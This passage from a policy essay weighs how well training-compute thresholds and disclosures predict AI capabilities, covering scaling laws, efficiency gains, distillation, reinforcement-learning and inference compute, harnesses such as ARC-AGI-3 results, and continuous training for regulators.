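L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Developers estimate E, a and b by training small models and fitting a curve to the results.

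Suppose that E is 1.9, the value that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used for their own models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Suppose also that b is 0.05 and that a model trained with 3.1×10^25 FLOP has a loss of 2.20 (both figures are invented). More compute can reduce only the 0.30 above E. The developer's planned run uses ten times as much compute, which multiplies that part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and so reduces it to 0.27. The total loss is then about 2.17. Because loss is an average of logarithms, it can be converted to a typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. That probability rises from 11.1 to 11.4 per cent.

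Fuller versions of the law, such as the one used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), replace the second term with two, one for the error from having too few parameters and one for the error from having too little data. Two runs with the same compute can therefore reach different losses if one developer divides it badly between parameters and data.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law relating training compute to loss in smaller models, and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's internal code. An outsider who knew only GPT-4's planned compute could not have made this prediction, because the power law's constants came from OpenAI's smaller runs.

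### From loss to a test score

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded predictions of its performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The method works only on problems that several smaller models can sometimes solve.

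GPT-4 also broke an earlier trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a decline, but GPT-4 did well.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed loss predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Results also depended on how a test was set up. On Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one study found a clean trend, while another that gave the models fewer answers to choose from found that scores changed direction.

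*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40 per cent and one wrong answer 35 per cent. A larger model might give them 45 and 50 per cent. The larger model would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

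Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. Such a formula should work best for a developer that uses similar methods for its small and large models. A regulator comparing several developers can't assume that their methods are similar.

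### From a test score to a dangerous skill

A regulator would most like to predict skills that current models lack, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Current models would all score close to zero on a good test of such a skill, so there would be no trend to extend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before scores begin to climb. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with the 15 hardest programming problems and left them out.

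Evaluators could look for simpler skills that usually appear before a dangerous capability. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory procedure is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether such precursors always appear first and predict the dangerous capability. Compute is even less specific than a precursor skill, because the same 3.1×10^26 FLOP could produce a model strong in biology or one strong in programming.

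### How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

A regulator without access to a developer's small runs can still compare the compute and test scores of published models. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 30 per cent error in the compute figure, the margin the European Commission allows, would change the expected score by only 1.4 points, so confirming the compute more precisely would add little to a forecast. Scores on a mathematics test rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but varied much more around the trend.

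Another comparison covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used it to separate four influences on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

- training compute;
- progress that all developers share;
- advantages that belong to one developer, the "secret sauce" of the title;
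- everything else about the individual model.

Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among 122 models from major developers. On average, ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

Models from the same developer also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If a regulator predicted a score of 50 per cent from a model's compute, release date and developer, a spread of that size would put the middle 80 per cent of outcomes between about 35 and 65 per cent.

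#### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model from the start of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute was about 5,000 times as large, which was enough by itself to account for the whole improvement in score, from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent.

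A regulator might still not have been able to predict GPT-4.5's score to within 10 or 20 per cent. Adding the estimated effects of extra compute, shared progress and a different developer to Llama 2's score gives about 96 per cent, which is 11 points too high, even though the estimates already take GPT-4.5's score into account. Compute also made less difference among large models. In the larger half of the 122 models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 80 per cent to 86 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at the average rate for all models.

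The compute figures for the largest models are also doubtful. The study uses a third party's estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's highest figures for the same run, 100,000 H100s for 165 days, give 5.6×10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, about a seventh as much. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without that third party's estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, so that finding deserves more confidence than the exact share they attribute to compute.

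#### The best score a given amount of compute allows

For a regulator preparing for the worst, the best model someone could build with a given amount of compute matters more than the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this limit from thousands of models, defining it as the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute would not exceed after post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, this limit was 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems.

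They then tested whether a limit estimated from one period's models still held for models released in the next period, usually a quarter later. It held on four of six tests, where the share of models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On mathematics the limit kept rising, so models were achieving scores that had recently been out of reach for models of the same size.

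These results are encouraging for knowledge tests, but predicting capability from a compute plan is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolating, but a frontier developer's next run will often use more compute than any earlier one. A regulator would also want to predict capability more than three months ahead.

#### Epoch's Capabilities Index

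A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Epoch AI also reports that general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date. Because compute and methods improved together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

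Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 units even with no extra compute. Tracking only compute would therefore have missed more than half of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent to compute, but their study leaves out reasoning models, which may explain the apparent conflict. According to Epoch AI, the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

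The Epoch Capabilities Index can't show how well compute predicts the capabilities of the newest models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Mandatory compute reports would give regulators the missing data and could help them improve later forecasts.

### How quickly do developers need less compute?

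Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Researchers often measure such gains in "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10^26 FLOP relative to the old methods.

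Estimates of the yearly gain differ partly because they measure different things. The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compares how much compute models from 2012 to 2023 needed to reach the same performance in pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, including a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

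Ho and colleagues derive their estimate from the capability index. They measured how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and got a slope of 0.168. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 units a year that didn't come from extra compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, a factor of about 6. The slope comes from just 12 models, in three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

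Catch-up progress is usually faster. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability level falls after someone has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, takes several capability levels, finds the models that reached each one with the least compute yet, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate across the levels was 16 times a year, and an average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement was about 60 times a year.

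| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3× | Pre-training efficiency, 2012 to 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× (7.5× over roughly 20 months) | Progress shared by all developers, without reasoning models |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6× (1 to 50) | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Ho and colleagues | About 9× (3 to 40) | Models with the most efficient methods of their time |
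| Epoch AI | About 10× (2 to 50) | The author's guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catch-up with existing capabilities |

None of these rates is well established. Mertens and colleagues' rate is an average, but they found that nearly all the shared progress came between their first two periods and almost none between the second and third. The estimate of 3 times a year assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who helped produce that estimate acknowledges a criticism that this assumption could have distorted it substantially.

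MIRI's figures also depend heavily on benchmark scores. A critic in the discussion of the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, called the result an overestimate, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. MIRI forecast a lower figure than its headline for the following year, at 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

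When predicting capability from a compute plan, uncertainty about how fast efficiency will improve matters far more than the precise number of FLOP. Two years from now, a run of 3.1×10^26 FLOP would have the effective compute of a 2.8×10^27 FLOP run today if efficiency tripled every year, or of a 7.9×10^28 FLOP run if it rose 16-fold every year. The second figure is 28 times the first, while the European margin for error in the plan is only 30 per cent. Heim and Koessler call effective compute a highly promising metric for this reason, but a regulator would have to know how good the developer's methods are to calculate it.

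### Who gains most from better methods?

Using a single yearly rate for improvements in methods assumes that they help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they improved it by a factor of 7.9.

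Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, helped more as compute grew. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times with 3×10^16. The other change whose benefit grew with compute was a better division of compute between parameters and training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

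If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from using old ones in larger training runs. Large developers would have gained the most, and a small developer couldn't expect its compute needs to fall at the historical rate. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23 FLOP.

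*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were already planning larger runs. A shortage of chips, or a law that made large runs expensive, might then lead researchers to look for methods that work better in small ones. If so, the past tendency of new methods to favour large runs would be a poor guide to what happens under a strict compute threshold.

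Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings among small models. Between the first and last models in their comparison, the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. Both studies may be right, because Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes in model design and did not test better training data. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data accounts for much of the measured progress. Some of that data comes from larger models.

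### Distillation

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, because the teacher's answers are often easier to learn from than ordinary text. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with only 3 per cent as much training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that distillation separates a model's capabilities from the original training run.

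If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need about 3×10^24, below the European threshold. Under the European counting rules, the student's developer wouldn't have to include the teacher's training compute. BERT was a small model with a narrow range of uses, and a student that matches its teacher on common tests may do worse on harder or less familiar work. But even a much less efficient distillation could keep a capable model below the threshold.

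Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. The first developer to reach a new level of capability cannot distil it from someone else's model, so its compute plan should still give warning of that capability. Later developers may be able to distil it, so their plans may not give the same warning.

### What a threshold misses after two years

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves by a constant factor each year. After two years, the compute needed is 10^26 FLOP divided by the square of that factor. If the factor is 3, that is about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The table also gives the number of H100s that could do this work in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and the time until the capability takes only 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

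| Gain per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s for 90 days | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | Never |
| 3× | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8×10^24 FLOP | 900 | 15 months |
| 16× | 3.9×10^23 FLOP | 130 | 10 months |

If methods became 3 times more efficient each year, the run would still be just above the European threshold after two years. At 6 times a year, it would be well below the threshold, and at 16 times it would need so few chips that a regulator could not expect to find it from satellite images or sales records. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

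The rates may not stay constant. The 16-fold rate applies only to capabilities that someone has already reached, so it is the relevant rate for developers who are catching up. If a frontier developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP, the last column gives a rough idea of how long a government has to prepare before others can match the model without crossing the European threshold. The government could use that time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks, for example.

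The growing number of large models is also a reason to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator that wants to follow only the most advanced developers should therefore raise its threshold, while one that wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous skill should lower it as methods improve. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, because a skill that helps someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous when better models appear. The European Commission's review has to consider both purposes.

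### Does compute measure risk?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds wrongly equate compute with risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises her as arguing that the relationship between the two is unstable, that more compute doesn't always bring more risk, and that thresholds don't account for capabilities that come from how people use a model after training.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold doesn't have to measure risk, because it is only a first filter. They call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators need both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions.

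The newer evidence supports Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable. Efficiency gains change what a given amount of compute can do, and the 41-fold differences between models from the same developer show that the relationship is loose even at one point in time. The evidence is mixed on whether capability always rises with compute. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pre-training often scored lower than others trained with less compute, but that the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. The post-training result should matter more to a regulator worried about what someone could make of a model, although it concerns test scores rather than harm.

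For developers at the frontier, the evidence favours Heim and Koessler. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the differences in capability there. They couldn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI got more from their compute than small developers did, because their estimates for those three companies were too uncertain. Developers at the frontier also have no stronger model to distil. A threshold that follows the frontier should therefore catch the next leading model, even if the regulator can't predict its score.

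Hooker's objection is much stronger for companies that build small, efficient models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Epoch AI's newsletter cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can achieve, so some of that advantage may come from the compute other models used to produce the data. A regulator would learn more from such a developer's compute plan if the developer also had to name its teacher models and sources of synthetic data.

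## What happens when more of the compute comes after pre-training?

Most of the evidence in the previous section links capability to pre-training compute. Developers now also improve their models with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL) and let the finished models use more compute each time they run. A developer could include both in its compute plan, but outsiders would find them harder to check than a pre-training run. Some capability gains need no extra compute.

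### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In pre-training, a model learns from text that already exists. In RL, it learns from text that it has to write first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems, using 80 Nvidia chips for a typical run. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all. An attempt could contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution.
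2. A program checked the final answers and scored each attempt 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.
3. The training software subtracted the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average was −0.5, so a right attempt got 1.5 and a wrong one got −0.5. If all 16 were right, or all were wrong, every result was zero and the model learned nothing from the problem.
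4. The software changed the weights to make attempts with positive results more likely and the others less likely. It then sent the new weights to the chips that generate attempts.

Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of the 80 chips to generating attempts and the other 16 to updating the weights. Other systems use all their chips for each stage in turn, and generation still takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took about 70 per cent of each step, scoring 5 to 13 per cent, and updates 21 to 23 per cent. *BatchGen* (2026) puts generation at 60 to 80 per cent. In a test with long attempts in *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 62 per cent of a step (1,946 of 3,135 seconds).

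Generation takes most of the chip time but not most of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and updating the model on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. With *RollPacker*'s timings, the chips would perform nine to ten times as many operations per second during updates as during generation.

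Generation is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must keep reloading the weights from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits generation in RL as it does when a company serves a model to customers. During a training update, the complete text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once.

Chips also stand idle when attempts differ in length. In *RollPacker*'s measurements, three-quarters of the attempts ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one case chips spent half of their total time waiting for the slowest worker.

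For these reasons, Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for RL, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. If the developer in the earlier sections used its 100,000 H100s for 90 days of RL, the chips would perform between 3.8×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP. That is at most half of the 3.1×10^26 FLOP it planned for pre-training, although the invoices for the chips would be the same in both cases.

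### What this does to outside checks

A cloud company can recognise pre-training partly by the heavy traffic between thousands of chips working on one job. Generating attempts looks much more like running a chatbot service, because each group of chips can work on its own attempts and exchange little with the others. The power pulse that Kimpson and colleagues' detector relies on would also be weaker. If the developer divided its chips as Khatri and colleagues did, only 20,000 of the 100,000 would be updating weights in step. The other 80,000 could be at a different site, where a power meter would probably register only inference.

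Cursor, a company that makes programming software, already separates the two kinds of work in this way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it trained its own model with RL while another company, Fireworks AI, generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters.

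If the changes total five gigabytes and a step takes 15 minutes, the average rate is about 44 megabits per second, which a home broadband line could carry. The cap on data transfer that Scher and Thiergart suggested might therefore stop distributed pre-training but still allow this kind of RL.

An inference provider could recognise the work more easily than someone reading a power meter could, because the customer would load new weights after every training step, which an ordinary chatbot service doesn't need to do. A regulator would therefore have to ask for records from inference providers as well as from the company that hosts the training cluster.

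### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run very likely used less compute. A regulator that ranked the two models by their compute plans would have expected GPT-4.5 to be better.

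Epoch AI reports that until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data, and says it varies by test.

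OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do so while Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming, though Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, a regulator watching for new pre-training runs would have noticed GPT-4.5 but missed the models that surpassed it.

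Extending the historical trend would have misled the regulator as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

The case is weaker evidence against broader measures of compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's largest run so far used more chips than Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5, which is consistent with that prediction but doesn't confirm it.

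### How large has post-training become?

DeepSeek used only about 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours to post-train DeepSeek-V3 as to pre-train it. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning (RL) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model DeepSeek released a month later, took 100,000 chip-hours, equal to 3.75 per cent of the pre-training total. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

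In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. xAI did not say whether "scale" meant operations or chip time. The difference matters because, at the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges, a chip-hour of RL provides half as many operations as a chip-hour of pre-training.

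The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor. In February, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that post-training had used more compute than the pre-training of the model it started from. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85 per cent of that later model's compute went into additional training and RL. The rest presumably went into Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that Cursor started from. If so, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot. The 85 per cent includes further pre-training on code, so RL accounts for only part of it. Cursor specialises in programming and didn't have to pre-train its own model, so these proportions may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

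#### What the extra compute buys

A regulator can't predict a model's capability just by adding its RL compute to its pre-training compute, because the two have different effects. Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token. In Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments, the model received only one score, right or wrong, for an attempt of up to 14,000 tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* emphasises this difference in efficiency.

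The gains from RL also level off. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1 (invented figures). It would solve 40 per cent of the problems after 10,000 chip-hours, 56 per cent after 100,000 and just under 60 per cent after a million.

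If the method is stable, a developer can use this curve to make predictions. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half followed it closely. But they tested the prediction only on the same kind of mathematics problem, and only up to twice the compute used for the fit.

An outsider would also have to know the developer's methods. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The starting model matters too, since a larger one using a sixth of the RL compute outperformed a smaller one.

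Post-training may have weakened the link between total compute and capability only temporarily. When post-training was 1 per cent of the total, a developer could triple it and barely change the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. After that, any large increase in RL would noticeably raise the total. A plan that includes RL should therefore give more warning of the next advance than it would have given of GPT-5.

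### Compute spent when the model runs

A developer or customer can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more inference compute. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best one. Several copies can work on a problem together, as in Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI says considers multiple hypotheses at once.

Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

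Longer reasoning can also raise a model's scores. In Cursor's comparison of programming models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 64.3 per cent at a higher setting, with the same weights.

Inference compute costs money every time someone uses the model, which limits how many people can afford the best results. In reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI argues that harder tasks require more inference, but that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. A capability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford today may therefore be cheap before long, even if nobody trains a larger model.

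### One model, two scores

A model's score can change a lot without any new training, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Its organiser, ARC Prize, tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

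With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
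|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More inference compute can't explain the difference in scores between the harnesses. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost 28 per cent less than the run that scored 62.7 per cent. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter. A compute plan that listed every operation in training and every token used at inference would not have shown this improvement.

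With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, yet the maximum setting cost the least of all. This is probably because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. However, it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved when its harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize itself ran the tests on Astra.

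ARC-AGI-3 is one narrow test, and ARC Prize warns that its games lack real-world complexity. A better harness might help much less with laboratory work or a long cyberattack. A regulator can't infer a single level of capability from a model's training compute, because capability also depends on the software that people build around the model.

### What a plan would have to include

To account for these changes, a developer would have to describe much more than its pre-training run. The table lists what a fuller plan could include and who else might hold evidence.

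| Part of the plan | What the developer would state | Who else might have records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | FLOP, chips, sites and dates | Cloud company, utility |
| Reinforcement learning | Starting model, FLOP, and chip-hours for generation and for updates | Cloud company, inference provider |
| Synthetic data | The model that produces it and the number of tokens | The provider of that model, if it is another company |
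| Internal inference | Share of capacity, and whether the results feed into training | Cloud company, for total chip use only |
| Updates to released models | Training compute so far and expected additions | Cloud company, for chip use only |
| Conditions of use | Longest reasoning time, number of parallel agents, type of harness | Evaluators with access to the model |

The plan should include internal inference because a company can run its own model with more compute, or a better harness, than it offers customers. Its staff may also use the model to write training data or do research for the next model. Only an audit of the company's job records could confirm most of this.

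Cursor has published a simple plan of this broader kind. It says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. A total is better than a figure for pre-training alone, but without a breakdown by training stage, a regulator couldn't tell whether to expect a much larger base model or far more RL.

Developers may also find RL harder to plan than pre-training. Khatri and colleagues' original method became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, and they had to change it to train for longer. A developer with the same problem might stop early, start again or try a different method. Developers could disclose a range for RL compute and narrow it once the run is under way.

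### When a model never stops training

A rule that requires notice before training assumes that training has a clear beginning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training process at Cursor that hardly has one. The company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions and uses the customers' reactions as scores. It then updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

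In this process, the model learns from the same attempts that customers pay for. The compute that produced them is therefore both inference and part of training, and a developer could reasonably record it as either. Dean and Larsen's example of an allocation report has a separate category for such work.

The timing of notices is just as hard to settle. A developer could release 67 new versions within the two weeks that the EU's AI Act allows for a notice, and more than 400 between consecutive quarterly dates in the American proposal. No single update would be large enough to justify a notice, even if the updates together eventually took the model over a threshold.

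So far, the amounts of compute are probably small. If each cycle uses five billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active parameters, as Composer 2 does, generating the tokens and learning from them would take about 1.3×10^21 FLOP. With a cycle every five hours, the developer would need four and a half years to add 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. But with a trillion tokens per cycle, it would need eight days.

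A regulator could deal with this by tracking a running total of each model's training compute. The developer might have to report each time the total had grown by 10^25 FLOP since the last notice, and at least once a quarter. Large RL runs, like the one OpenAI held back in August 2026, can still have their own notices because they have a beginning.

### Does total capacity still set a limit?

One reply to this is that every use of compute needs chips. A developer with 100,000 H100s can't perform more than 7.7×10^26 16-bit operations in 90 days, whether it uses them for pre-training, RL or serving customers. A regulator that has confirmed the total would therefore not need to know which stage each chip is working on.

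The reply is correct, and GPT-5 is some evidence for it. OpenAI's training compute probably fell between the two models while its total R&D compute rose along with capability. Capacity is also what outsiders can check best.

Capacity also limits how much work a model can do at once. Suppose the developer's finished model has a trillion active parameters and runs on the same 100,000 chips at 10 per cent utilisation. It could generate about 5 million tokens per second, enough for almost 100,000 copies each writing 50 tokens per second. A government worried about large numbers of AI agents working inside a company could learn a good deal from that figure.

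But the limit is very loose for the largest developers. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed the planned run 17 times in 90 days, so a regulator who knew the fleet's size could not have predicted from it whether the next model would be a small advance or a large one. Nor could the regulator have predicted a change like the new harness, which raised Astra's score while using fewer tokens.

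The relevant chips also don't all belong to the developer. Cursor started from a model that Moonshot had trained and generated its attempts on Fireworks AI's clusters. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further or give it more time to reason, so the developer's own capacity doesn't limit what they do.

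## Could compute disclosure replace the disclosure of capability forecasts?

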